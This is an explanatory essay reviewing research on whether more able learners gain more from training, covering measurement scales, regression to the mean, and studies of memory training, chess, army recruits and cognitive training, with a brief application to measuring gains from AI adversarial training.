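# Do higher-ability learners gain more from training? Evidence from people, and what it implies for AI robustness

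## What it means to gain more from training

Since the 1950s, educational psychologists have studied whether the same training helps more able and less able learners equally. Some researchers hold that more able learners improve more, and others that less able learners do. A third group thinks the answer depends on how the course is taught, and a fourth thinks people differ a lot in where they start but not much in how fast they learn.

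The question also matters to AI safety researchers. Developers train AI models to resist attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. If more capable models gain more protection from the same training, defence will get easier as the technology advances; otherwise, developers will need more or better training to keep up. Seventy years of research on human learners may suggest which to expect, although people and models learn in very different ways.

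Much of the disagreement is about what "higher-ability", "gain" and "more" mean. Each has several possible definitions, and the answer depends on which ones you choose.

### What counts as ability

Preacher and Sterba (2019), in *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions*, define aptitude as any characteristic that forecasts a person's chance of success under a given treatment, a definition they take from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow. A treatment here is the training or teaching method under study. The definition is deliberately broad and covers at least three different things.

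General ability is what intelligence and reasoning tests measure, and it carries over from one subject to another. Prior knowledge is what a learner already knows about the subject of the course. Baseline skill is how well the learner performs the trained task before training. A talented mathematician who has never seen a chessboard has high general ability, no prior knowledge of chess and almost no baseline skill at it. An office worker may have quite a lot of prior knowledge about phishing (fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender) but little baseline skill at avoiding it, and still click on a link in a phishing message.

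In most groups of people these traits go together, so a study of one can easily pick up the effect of another. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) pooled 493 studies of prior knowledge and excluded tests of general ability from its measure. It could relate prior knowledge to one common measure of gain in 69 of those studies. Only three of the 69 made it possible to control for intelligence as well, and none assigned prior knowledge at random. So if learners with more prior knowledge gain more in such a study, or gain less, the cause could be their knowledge or their intelligence.

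Some researchers measure several aptitudes at once. Edelsbrunner, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond linear regression*, reanalysed an experiment in which 593 fifth- and sixth-graders were either taught how to design a fair test or worked on experiments without explicit instruction. They treated prior knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension as separate influences on how much the instruction helped, because the three may have different effects.

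Gain is calculated from the baseline score, so an unlucky day at the first test lowers the baseline and raises the gain. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) describes a demonstration that measurement error alone can create an apparent link between first scores and gains. This effect is related to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. Errors in a separate test of general ability don't affect the calculated gain in this way.

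### The equation behind the question

Gain here means the change in performance that training causes. This differs from the final level of performance and from the rise between a first and second test, because people also improve by growing older or by taking the same test again. To isolate gain, a researcher compares trained and untrained learners of the same aptitude. To see whether gain depends on aptitude, the researcher repeats the comparison at another level of aptitude. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, therefore put the minimum at four data points.

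Four data points are also what it takes to fill in the standard equation:

Y = b0 + b1A + b2T + b3(A × T)

Y is the score at the end. A is aptitude; for simplicity, let it be 0 for a weak learner and 1 for a strong one. T is 1 for learners who had the training and 0 for those who did not. (The full statistical model adds a term for chance.) Each coefficient then has a plain meaning:

- b0 is the score of a weak learner without training.
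- b1 is the strong learner's lead when neither has had training.
- b2 is what training adds to the weak learner's score.
- b3 is the difference between what training adds for the strong learner and what it adds for the weak one.

The gain from training is the score with training minus the score without it, which equals b2 + b3A. The strong learner's head start, b1, cancels out, and b2 is the same for everyone, so any difference in gain between learners comes from b3. If b3 is positive, the strong learner gains more; if it is negative, the weak learner does; if it is zero, they gain equally. Statisticians call a non-zero b3 an interaction, or an aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI) when A is an aptitude and T a treatment.

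Interactions can be ordinal or crossover. In an ordinal interaction everybody gains, but unequally. Preacher and Sterba give examples of both kinds of inequality from a set of trials in early reading and mathematics. In two of the trials most children benefited and those with low first scores benefited most, while in another the children with larger vocabularies pulled further ahead. In a crossover interaction, one method is better for some learners and worse for others, so if you plot scores against aptitude for each method, the lines cross. A crossover gives a school a reason to assign pupils to methods by aptitude, whereas an ordinal interaction gives it no reason to withhold the better method from anyone.

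Whether an interaction appears ordinal or disordinal can depend on whom the researcher tested. Smith and Sechrest imagine two therapies that work equally well when given by therapists with two years of experience, while one works better when given by therapists with four. If the same trends held back to complete beginners, the lines would cross, and the other therapy would work better when beginners gave it. A study without beginners would report an ordinal interaction.

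### Why final scores do not answer it

Abler learners usually end up with higher scores, but that doesn't show that they gained more from training. Suppose five learners start at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points and training adds exactly ten points to each. The correlation between starting score and final score is 1, even though ability had no influence on the gain. The correlation would also be 1 if the training had been worthless and nobody's score had changed, because it measures whether people keep their places in the ranking.

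The relation between starting score and gain follows a different formula. Write r for the correlation between first and final scores, and SD for the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The correlation between first score and gain (in points) then has the same sign as

r × SD(final) − SD(first)

Since r is almost always below 1, this can be positive only if the scores spread out during training. With an r of 0.53, for instance, the final scores would have to spread nearly 1.9 times as widely as the first ones for the stronger starters to gain more on average.

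That value of r is realistic, since it is the average correlation Simonsmeier and colleagues found between prior knowledge and later knowledge. Yet prior knowledge had an average correlation of −0.26 with gain in points, and of −0.06 with normalised gain, which is the gain as a share of the largest gain still possible. The second figure is too small to distinguish from zero. They point out that many researchers, including themselves in earlier work, had read correlations between prior and later knowledge as evidence about learning. Readers of the older literature on ability and training have to watch for this mistake.

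### One result on three scales

Even with the right four data points, researchers still have to choose how to measure the gain. Suppose a weak learner and a strong learner go through the same training. The weak learner's error rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the strong learner's falls from 20% to 8.6%.

| Measure of gain | Weak learner | Strong learner | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 11.4 | Weak |
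| Normalised gain | 25% | 57% | Strong |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 | Neither |

Subtracting the score before training from the score after it gives the gain in percentage points. On that scale, the strong learner gained 11.4 points and the weak learner gained 20, so b3 is −8.6. But the strong learner made few errors before training and could not have gained more than 20 points.

Normalised gain allows for this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement, which gives the share of errors removed. The weak learner removed 20 of every 80 errors, and the strong learner removed 11.4 of every 20. The measure comes from physics teaching. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* explains it with the example of a class whose score rises from 44% to 63%, which is 34% of its possible gain.

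Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Training raises the weak learner's odds from 0.25 to 0.67 and the strong learner's from 4 to about 10.6, multiplying both by roughly 2.7. The logarithm turns that multiplication into an addition of 0.98 for both learners, so b3 is zero.

There is no arithmetical mistake anywhere in the table. The three rows describe the same event.

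This also happens with real test scores. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) applied two measures of learning, normalised gain and Cohen's d (the gain divided by the spread of the scores), to test scores from 4,551 students in 89 American college science and mathematics courses. The two measures led to different conclusions about who had learned more, and Nissen and colleagues judged normalised gain to be biased in favour of groups that start high. An example from Simonsmeier and colleagues shows why. A learner who goes from 0% to 50% and a learner who goes from 80% to 90% both have a normalised gain of 50%, although the first learned five times as much of the material.

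When outcomes are simply right or wrong, there is a good statistical argument for measuring gains in log-odds. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary linear analysis of yes/no outcomes produces false interactions at a high rate, especially when the outcome is rare or nearly universal. In one example, a study of depression, genetic risk seemed to matter more for people who had been through trauma. The lines for people with and without trauma had clearly different slopes on the probability scale but were parallel in log-odds.

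But this doesn't make log-odds the true scale of learning. Using them assumes that a particular S-shaped curve links performance to a hidden quantity, and nobody has checked that curve for most skills. In *Issues With Interactions*, Rohrer and Arslan (2021) argue that the right scale depends on the decision somebody has to make. They simulate a company whose mentoring programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site and from 4.5% to 1.1% among staff at home. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the staff on site, where the programme prevents 13.9 resignations per hundred people instead of 3.4. But the programme cut the risk of resignation by 76% at home and only 30% on site, and its effect was also larger at home in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan suggest that if a temporary crisis caused the high rate on site, the company may do better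 in the long run to mentor the staff at home.

### Interactions that no rescaling removes

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) raised the general problem. Psychologists measure the probability of a response to study something that underlies it, such as the strength of a memory. Unless they can specify how the two are related, they may learn little about the memory from an interaction in the probabilities. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with an example from Loftus. Over 100 kilometres, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes for a driver who was going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes for one who was going 60.

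Some interactions survive any such change of scale. Suppose weak learners score 40% after a heavily guided course and 30% after an unguided one, while strong learners score 80% and 90%. On any scale that keeps higher scores higher, the guided course will still be better for the weak learners and worse for the strong ones. This is a crossover interaction, which Wagenmakers and colleagues call nonremovable. An interaction qualifies if the lines cross when the graph is drawn with either aptitude or treatment on the horizontal axis; they don't have to cross in both versions.

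The second way of drawing it matters when comparing training with no training. Suppose training raises a weak learner's score from 20% to 70% and a strong learner's from 50% to 60%. Both learners improve, and the weak learner overtakes the strong one. The strong learner's rise from 50% to 60% falls entirely within the weak learner's rise from 20% to 70%, so the weak learner gains more on any scale.

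If training helps everyone, and the learners who were ahead on the test stay ahead, then some rescaling of the scores will always make the gains equal. Most courses meet these conditions. Whether abler or weaker learners gained more from such a course therefore depends on the scale used. Either claim can still be useful if the scale suits the purpose, but researchers need to justify their choice of scale.

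One way to avoid this problem is to compare learners who differ in general ability but start with the same score on the trained task. Whoever finishes higher has then gained more, on any scale. This works only if the learners were really equal at the start. If the first test was so hard that everyone scored near zero, it may have hidden large differences. Wagenmakers and colleagues class such cases as borderline for this reason, and warn against basing conclusions on a condition that is too hard or too easy.

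Few published interactions are nonremovable. Wagenmakers and colleagues checked all 88 articles published in *Psychology and Aging* in 2008 and found 66 significant interactions of the four-data-point kind, of which four were nonremovable. They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and only four recognised from a graph that an interaction might depend on the scale.

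### Cronbach's proposal

The search for aptitude-treatment interactions goes back to Lee Cronbach's presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957), which described a field split in two. Experimental psychologists changed people's conditions, compared the averages, and treated differences between individuals as error. Correlational psychologists, who built aptitude tests, studied those differences and treated variation in conditions as a nuisance. In the equation, the experimenters were estimating b2 and the testers b1, and hardly anyone was studying b3.

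Cronbach thought this led both groups to bad advice. The experimenter looks for the best treatment and gives it to everyone, while the tester takes the treatment as fixed and picks the people who will do well under it. Cronbach drew the expected payoff of each treatment as a line that rises with aptitude. Where the lines cross, a school does better by dividing its pupils between the treatments than by giving all of them the one with the best average. Where the lines run parallel, the aptitude test may predict success very well and still be useless for choosing a treatment. He doubted that a general intelligence test was the right tool for dividing pupils between college preparation and other courses, because it predicts success in everything and so is a poor guide to where a given pupil would do better.

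He wanted a single discipline that would study people and treatments together and design teaching methods for groups of learners with particular patterns of aptitude. He acknowledged that this plan assumed aptitude-treatment interactions exist. Later researchers could reproduce few of them. The one study he described in detail came from Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some children saw a sound film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, and matched groups read the text of the soundtrack. Average comprehension hardly differed, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with what children learned from the film and only 0.30 with what they learned from the text.

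These correlations suggest a crossover but don't establish one. If scores were equally spread in the two groups, abler children did better with the film and less able children with the text, since the averages were about the same. But as Rohrer and Arslan explain, a correlation depends on how widely scores scatter as well as on how steeply they rise with ability, so two groups can have the same slope and different correlations. Establishing a crossover in Cronbach's example would require knowing the slopes.

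### Adversarial training

For AI models, the treatment of most interest is adversarial training. Developers construct inputs that make a model fail, pair each with the correct response, and train the model on the pairs. They commonly measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model fail on inputs it would otherwise handle correctly.

An attack success rate is an error rate, so the choice of scale matters here too. The earlier example could describe two models, a weaker one whose attack success rate falls from 80% to 60% and a stronger one whose rate falls from 20% to 8.6%. The weaker model gains more in percentage points, but the stronger one blocks a larger share of the attacks that succeeded before training. Their gains in log-odds are equal. An attacker who can keep trying might instead care about the average number of attempts until one works. If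 each attempt is independent, training raises that number from 1.25 to about 1.7 for the weaker model, and from 5 to nearly 12 for the stronger.

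## The view that abler learners gain more

Magnification is the pattern in which learners who start stronger gain more. The reason to expect it is that ability tests measure much the same capacities that learning requires. To follow an explanation, a pupil has to pay attention, remember its beginning until the end, and work out how it fits with what they already know. A pupil who scores well on ability tests should therefore learn more from an hour of teaching. They then start the next lesson knowing more, which makes it easier to follow too.

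Even a small difference in the rate of learning can grow large in this way. Suppose two children can each read 1,000 words. One increases her total by 3% each month, and the other by 4%. After a month they are ten words apart, and after a year about 175. After five years the first child can read about 5,900 words and the second about 10,500. Most of that gap comes from compounding. If the children had learned a steady 30 and 40 words a month, they would be only 600 words apart after five years.

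When growth compounds, the gap between two children can widen even if they learn at the same rate. If one child knows 1,200 words and another knows 1,000, and both vocabularies grow by 3% a month, the lead grows from 200 words to nearly 1,200 in five years, but the first child still knows 20% more words than the second. Whether she has pulled ahead therefore depends on whether you measure the gap in words or as a percentage.

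Gains also compound only while there is more to learn. Once a child has learned all 26 letters of the alphabet, a slower classmate can catch up.

### Reading

Stanovich (1986), in *Matthew effects in reading*, used this kind of feedback to explain why some children keep falling further behind at school. In a Matthew effect, an initial gap widens over time because those who are ahead learn more. The name comes from the statement in the Gospel of Matthew that whoever has will receive more.

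Stanovich described two processes behind it. In a reciprocal relationship, reading ability and another mental skill improve each other. For example, a large vocabulary makes books easier to understand, and children pick up vocabulary from books. In an organism-environment correlation, children with different advantages end up in different surroundings. A good reader is likely to own more books, choose harder ones and have friends who read.

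Only reciprocal relationships bear directly on whether abler learners gain more from the same training. If a good reader gets through thirty books a year and a poor reader gets through three, the good reader may learn more just by practising ten times as much. The gap between their scores would grow even if both learned the same amount from each page.

The theory is discouraging for remedial teaching. *What are these Matthew effects*, from the National Institute for Direct Instruction, which promotes a scripted teaching method, explains that a reading problem can continue to affect a pupil after a teacher has dealt with its cause. A ten-year-old who finally learns to sound out words still lacks the vocabulary that classmates built up over years of reading. This would explain why such pupils progress slowly and why better reading often does little for their other schoolwork.

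The evidence that reading gaps widen is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Individual Differences in Reading Development* (Pfost, Hattie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 25 years of studies that followed good and poor readers. The results were inconsistent and did not strongly support widening as a general pattern.

Part of the trouble is the problem of scale. *In search of Matthew effects in reading* argues that current literacy tests only rank children, so a point may not mean the same amount of reading skill at every level. The paper also explores comparing children of different ages who have the same score, which is close to the equal-start comparison described earlier.

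School records are a poor test of whether abler learners gain more, because scores reflect more than the lessons everyone attended. Good readers read more outside class, which widens gaps, while teachers may spend extra time on poor readers, which narrows them. Experiments that give everyone the same training avoid most of this problem.

### Twenty sessions of memory training

*Do the Effects of Working Memory Training Depend on Baseline Ability Level?* (Foster, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the cleaner experiments. Working-memory capacity is the ability to hold and use information despite distraction, and it correlates strongly with reasoning ability. The researchers recruited adults aged 18 to 35 who had scored in the top or bottom third on earlier tests of this capacity, and 116 completed the study, 59 with high capacity and 57 with low. Because these tests were separate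 from the training scores, regression to the mean could not inflate the low group's gains.

Each person trained for 20 sessions on one of three kinds of task:

- In complex span training, people alternated between a small problem, such as a sum, and an item to remember, such as a letter, and then recalled all the items in order.
- In running span training, letters or locations appeared one after another, and people had to recall the last few without knowing in advance when the list would end.
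- In visual search, the comparison task, people had half a second to find an odd item in a crowded display and say which way it faced.

The tasks became harder when people got more than 85% right and easier when they fell below 70%. Everyone who finished earned $300, plus $4 for each new level reached and $2 for each session without slipping back.

The high- and low-capacity groups both improved a lot at whatever they practised. The gap between them widened significantly on two of the four memory tasks. It also appeared to widen on the other two, but not by a statistically significant amount. On both visual search tasks, the gap stayed about the same.

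The visual search result makes the other results more convincing. If the low-capacity group had fallen behind because of boredom or poor motivation, it should have fallen behind in visual search too. The high-capacity group seems to have had an advantage only in training that used the capacity in which the groups differed. Foster and colleagues suggest that people with high capacity may be better at inventing strategies for a particular memory task.

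But the high-capacity group was also younger (20 on average, against nearly 25), and all but two of its members were university students, compared with fewer than half of the low-capacity group. Students may simply have had more recent practice at memorizing things.

The researchers also tested whether the training carried over to tasks that people had not practised. It did so credibly in only one case, a test called rotation span, in which people remember a series of arrows while judging whether rotated letters are mirror images. Complex span training improved scores on this test, and the averages supply the four data points needed to compare gains:

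| Group | Training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High capacity | Complex span | 38.95 | 50.15 | +11.20 |
| High capacity | Visual search | 40.45 | 38.42 | −2.03 |
| Low capacity | Complex span | 20.34 | 25.95 | +5.61 |
| Low capacity | Visual search | 17.30 | 17.72 | +0.42 |

Relative to visual search, complex span training added about 13 points for the high-capacity group and about 5 for the low-capacity group. The difference in gain, b3, is therefore about 8 points in favour of the high-capacity group, which suggests magnification but was far from statistically significant. The difference also depends on the scale, since both groups' scores rose by just under 30% after complex span training.

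The training did not improve either group's reasoning. So the high-capacity group gained more from memory practice, but mostly in skill at memory tasks.

*The relationship between baseline cognitive ability and working memory training improvement* combined the results of several studies of complex span training in healthy young adults and also found that people who began with higher working memory or reasoning ability improved more during training. Some researchers have reported the opposite for other kinds of cognitive training, as the next section discusses.

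### Decades of chess

Twenty sessions is a short time for learning to compound. Chess players practise for decades without running out of things to learn. Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, followed players through their careers. More intelligent players benefited more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age.

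According to the University of Graz, where the study's co-author Roland Grabner works, numerical intelligence helped players most, probably because it helps them calculate moves, while general visual-spatial thinking hardly mattered. The university adds that intelligence is no substitute for practice.

Chess ratings suit this question better than most test scores. In the standard system, a 400-point rating lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one, whether they are club players or grandmasters. Ratings therefore work like log-odds, and they have no maximum. A widening gap in ratings can't come from a test that was too easy for the weaker players or too hard for the stronger ones.

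But nobody assigned the players to a training programme. Players who practised the same amount may have practised very differently, and a more intelligent player might have found a better coach or learned more from books between games. Stanovich's organism-environment correlation could therefore produce some of the effect. Inverse's *Is intelligence or practice more important in chess* reports that the researchers themselves said intelligence and practice are so intertwined that the influence of each is hard to pinpoint.

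People who stay in competitive chess for decades are also an unusual group. If less intelligent players tend to give up when they stop improving, those who remain will be the ones who benefited from practice. That would make the effect of intelligence look smaller than it is.

### Recruits learning the same tasks

The US Army has some of the most detailed data on how people of very different ability learn the same thing. In 1966 the Department of Defense lowered its mental standards for recruits to the legal minimum, and the Army needed to know how to train the people it now admitted. In *Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges*, Fox, Taylor and Caylor (1969) taught eight military tasks to 183 new recruits, though no recruit learned all eight. They grouped the recruits by percentile on the Army's entrance test, with 90 to 99 as the high group, 45 to 55 as the middle and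 10 to 21 as the low.

Fox and colleagues designed the teaching to suit the low group. Each recruit had an instructor to himself, who used simple language and plenty of pictures and corrected him after every response. On most tasks, training went on until the recruit reached a set standard or ran out of trials. The high group still learned much faster:

| Task | Measure | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
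| Naming 26 map symbols | Learned all of them by trial 3 | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| Assembling a rifle | Under 70 seconds by trial 7 | 78% | 50% | 26% |
| Preparing a missile for launch (34 steps) | Average prompts needed | 22.9 | 42.9 | 133.0 |
| Plotting enemy aircraft | Average trials needed | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

The figures in the last two rows understate how hard these tasks were for the low group. About a quarter of its members never reached the standard, and Fox and colleagues counted them as if they had needed only the maximum number of trials.

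The best evidence of unequal gains comes from the phonetic alphabet (Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and so on). Before training, the three groups did not differ significantly in how many of the words they knew. By the third trial, everyone in the high group had learned all 26, compared with fewer than half of the low group. Since the groups started at about the same level, the high group had gained more by then, whatever scale is used to measure the gain. Low first scores are also less likely to hide differences in skill on this test, because recruits either know each word or don't.

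The gaps then tended to close. On the rifle tasks, the difference between the groups was largest at the start and shrank steadily with practice. The first timed trial already included instruction, and much of the high group's lead may have come from learning more from it. Using that trial as the baseline leaves out any such learning and makes the weaker recruits appear to have gained more, because they cut more seconds from their times. On tasks with a fixed end point, such as learning 26 words, slower recruits could catch up if they had enough trials, although some never did.

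The slower learners did not necessarily learn less thoroughly. When recruits had mastered the missile procedure, the instructors took away the written checklist without warning and had them do it again. Everyone needed more prompts than before, 10.4 more in the high group and 7.4 more in the low group. Fox and colleagues think the low group had relied less on the checklist and more on memory. The low group had also practised the procedure many more times, and its slowest members, who never mastered it, did not take this test.

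It is hard to say which ability made the difference, because the entrance test covered verbal skill, arithmetic, familiarity with tools and spatial reasoning, and so measured schooling and experience as well as general ability. Some recruits in the low group could not read. The instructors read material aloud and accepted spoken answers on the symbol and alphabet tasks, but men who couldn't read the study cards would still have found the three minutes of study harder. The test score was also far from decisive for individuals. On almost every task, a few men from the low group learned as fast as men from the other two groups.

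### Ability tests and job training

Personnel psychologists have much larger samples. They have spent decades measuring how well general mental ability predicts success at work, and Schmidt and Hunter's long-standing 1998 estimate put its correlation with job performance at 0.51. That figure includes a correction for range restriction. Employers tend to hire applicants with high scores, and researchers can observe the job performance only of those hired, who are more alike in ability than the whole group of applicants. This makes the observed correlation smaller than it would be if employers had hired everyone, and the correction tries to undo this.

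Recent estimates are lower. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* explains that Sackett and colleagues showed researchers had often applied these corrections inappropriately. Their revised figure was 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people in 153 samples. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

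Not everyone accepts the revisions. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and disputes that the true figure is much lower than psychologists used to think. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* objects instead that researchers often measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which are rather different from success in training or skill at the work itself. In a large US Army project, general mental ability had a corrected correlation of only 0.15 with a measure based on ratings by supervisors and peers. Its correlation with general soldiering proficiency, which drew on knowledge and hands-on tests as well as ratings, was 0.65 after correction and 0.47 before.

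So the downward revisions concern job performance and don't show that ability matters less for learning in training. But a high correlation between ability and training results wouldn't show whether abler learners gain more, because it is normally based on final scores. Among people who have all taken the course, scores rise with ability at a rate of b1 + b3, where b1 is the head start and b3 is the difference in gain. Separating the two requires an untrained group, or at least a test before the course.

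The exception is a course on something completely new. If nobody can do the task without training, b1 is zero and b3 accounts for the whole relationship between ability and final score. A course on newly invented equipment may come close to this, but a course in electronics doesn't, because some trainees will already have experience repairing radios. Personnel studies would be much more useful evidence on magnification if they separated these two kinds of course.

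### Programmes offered to everyone

Magnification would be a problem for governments, which often fund educational programmes to narrow the gap between disadvantaged children and others. In *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* (2005), the psychologists Ceci and Papierno argued that many kinds of programme widen the gap if everyone can use them, because disadvantaged children gain but advantaged children gain more.

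Suppose a programme raises the average score of disadvantaged children from 50 to 58 and that of advantaged children from 80 to 92. If both groups take part, the gap grows from 30 points to 34. If only the disadvantaged children take part, it shrinks to 22. The disadvantaged children score 58 either way. Whether to offer the programme to everyone therefore depends on how much a society cares about the gap and how much it wants to raise its best students' scores. Ceci and Papierno called for a national policy that addresses this choice explicitly.

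A gap that widens under a universal programme is only indirect evidence about ability. Advantaged children usually come from richer families, which isn't the same as being better at learning. They may also attend more sessions or get help at home, and so receive more of the programme without learning more from each hour of it. To show magnification in the strict sense, researchers would have to compare children who received the same amount of the programme.

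### Speed and eventual gain

The studies differ in the ability they measured, the task and the length of training:

| Study | Ability | Task and length | Gap between stronger and weaker learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Working-memory capacity | Memory tasks, 20 sessions | Widened clearly on two of four |
| Foster and colleagues | Working-memory capacity | Visual search, 20 sessions | Stayed the same |
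| Fox and colleagues | Army entrance test | Short military tasks, up to seven hours in all | Opened early, then mostly narrowed |
| Vaci and colleagues | Intelligence, especially numerical | Chess, decades | Widened |
| Pfost and colleagues | Early reading skill | Reading, years of school | No general pattern |

The first four rows are consistent with each other if ability mainly affects how fast people learn tasks that draw on it. In a task that can be fully mastered, faster learners master it first, and the others catch up if the training lasts long enough. In an open-ended task such as chess, faster learners keep improving and the gap can keep growing. Visual search demands little working memory, so people with high capacity had no advantage in learning it.

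The evidence that abler learners gain more is strongest for general ability and working memory. It is much weaker for existing knowledge of the subject, which did not predict larger gains in the meta-analysis by Simonsmeier and colleagues. Researchers also cannot assign people to be more or less able, so age, schooling and experience could explain part of every difference in the table.

If ability mostly affects speed, the difference in gain depends on when training stops. Fox and colleagues describe an earlier study of tank training in which the Army varied the length of instruction. In most skill areas, high-aptitude trainees given half the standard time did at least as well as low-aptitude trainees given three times the standard time. This would have appeared as a large difference in learning if every trainee had taken a course of the same length, and as a sixfold difference in hours if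 each had stayed until he passed.

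## The view that weaker learners gain more

Compensation means that learners who start weaker gain more. The argument for it is that strong performers often do well because they already do what the course teaches. Suppose a class has to memorise sixteen words. Some pupils picture each word in a familiar place, such as bread on the doorstep, and remember fourteen. Others repeat the words under their breath and remember seven. A lesson on picturing words gives the second group a much better method, but the first group learns little from it.

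Weaker learners can also gain more because they lack groundwork. A pupil who never learned to carry when adding gets most long sums wrong. An hour on carrying may correct nearly all of them, but it does nothing for a classmate who can already carry. Some psychologists extend the argument to old age. They think part of mental decline comes from people not using abilities they still have, so the people whose abilities have declined most from disuse should gain the most from training.

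If weaker learners generally gain more from training, a school course could help every pupil and also narrow the gap between the stronger and weaker ones.

### Evidence from 25 papers

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of cognitive training, which means exercises intended to improve abilities such as memory and attention. The researchers searched the literature from 1980 to 2018 for studies that measured an ability, trained it and measured it again. They collected 82 correlations between baseline and gain from 25 papers. The average was about −0.42, so people who started lower tended to improve more. (The published figure is −0.45, on a transformed scale used for averaging correlations.)

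The researchers also asked whether the type of training matters. Strategy training teaches an explicit method, such as linking words to places, while process training has people practise a task repeatedly. Earlier reviewers had suspected that strategy training helps strong performers more and process training helps weak performers more.

The meta-analysis could not settle this. Only three papers used strategy training, all training memory for specific facts and events. The other 22 used process training, all training the control of attention and behaviour, mostly working memory. Any difference could therefore come from the type of training or from the ability trained. The estimates are about −0.62 for strategy training and −0.39 for process training, the reverse of what the reviewers had suspected. With only three papers on strategy training, though, the difference could easily be chance.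 The correlations also varied much more than chance would explain, and differences between healthy people and patients did not account for that variation.

The bigger problem is that all 82 correlations relate a baseline score to a gain that researchers calculated by subtracting a baseline score. The meta-analysis also accepted studies without a control group.

### How chance produces compensation

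If you roll a die twice and call the second number minus the first the "gain", the correlation between the first number and the gain is −0.71 over many pairs of rolls, even though the die hasn't changed. This happens because the second roll can only match or exceed a 1, and can only match or fall below a 6.

Test scores are more stable than dice, but they also contain some luck. Smoleń, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2018), in *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable*, argue that this explains most of the published evidence for compensation. Their argument starts by splitting each score into a true value and a chance error:

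pretest = V + e1

post-test = V + G + e2

V is the person's true ability before training, G is the true gain, and e1 and e2 are the errors on the two days. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

observed gain = G + e2 − e1

The pretest error, e1, is part of the pretest score and, with its sign reversed, part of the observed gain. Suppose training adds exactly 5 points to everyone's true score. A pupil with a true score of 50 who has a bad day and gets 40 will score about 55 next time, an apparent gain of 15. If she has a good day and gets 60 instead, she will appear to lose 5. Pupils with the lowest pretest scores are more likely than others to have had a bad day, so they will appear to gain most, an effect called regression to the mean.

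When everyone truly gains the same amount, the covariance of pretest and observed gain (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) equals minus the variance of e1, so it is negative whenever the test contains any error. In their published derivation, Smoleń and colleagues mistakenly write the error in the gain as +e1, reasoning that adding random noise has the same effect as subtracting it. That is true for the gain alone, but the pretest contains the same e1, so a plus sign would make the correlation positive. Their simulations don't depend on this step because they generate the scores directly.

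The educational researchers Robert Linn and Jeffrey Slinde gave a formula for the size of the correlation. With r again for the correlation between pretest and post-test, the correlation of pretest with gain is

(r × SD(final) − SD(first)) / √(SD(first)² + SD(final)² − 2r × SD(first) × SD(final))

The top line is the expression that gave the sign of this correlation earlier. If the two spreads are equal, they cancel, and the formula reduces to

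−√((1 − r)/2)

When r is 0, as with the dice, the correlation between first score and gain is −√0.5, or about −0.71. When r is 0.8, it is −√0.1, or about −0.32. For this reason, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke recovery, gives −0.71 rather than zero as the proper benchmark when first and final scores are unrelated.

| Correlation of pretest with post-test | Correlation of pretest with gain, if spreads are equal |
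|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.65 | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 |

The third row matches the average in the meta-analysis. If everybody in those 25 papers had gained the same amount, and their pretest and post-test scores had correlated at 0.65, the average would still have been −0.42. A correlation of 0.65 is ordinary for psychological tests, whose reliability rarely exceeds 0.8, as Smoleń and colleagues point out. The average therefore can't count as evidence that weaker performers caught up. Some of them may really have done so, and the spreads may have changed, so this doesn't prove that chance produced the whole average.

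Some studies have found correlations too strong for this explanation alone. Smoleń and colleagues cite one of −0.81 among 25 adults and another of −0.89 among 20 older adults. If pretest and post-test scores are equally spread out and not negatively related, the formula can't give a correlation stronger than −0.71. The final scores in these studies were probably less spread out than the pretest scores. Weaker learners may have caught up, but the test may also have been too easy, and in groups this small the result could be due to chance.

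Researchers have known about this problem since at least 1956, when Lord's *The Measurement of Growth* offered a formula for estimating a student's true gain because simple subtraction gave misleading answers.

### What a control group can fix

Researchers can control for regression to the mean by giving the same two tests to people who have had no training. The untrained group's scores will regress too, so any extra change in the trained group should come from the training, provided researchers compare the right things.

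*Cognitive training gain transfer in cognitively healthy aging* (2025), a German study of healthy older people, counted trained people as successes if they improved during training and also beat the control group's average change on a second task. Of 180 people, 74 qualified, and they had started much lower on the second task than the rest. But anyone whose first score on that task was lowered by bad luck was more likely to beat the average, trained or not. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to check whether low starters in the control group beat the average just as often, but they used only the control group's average.

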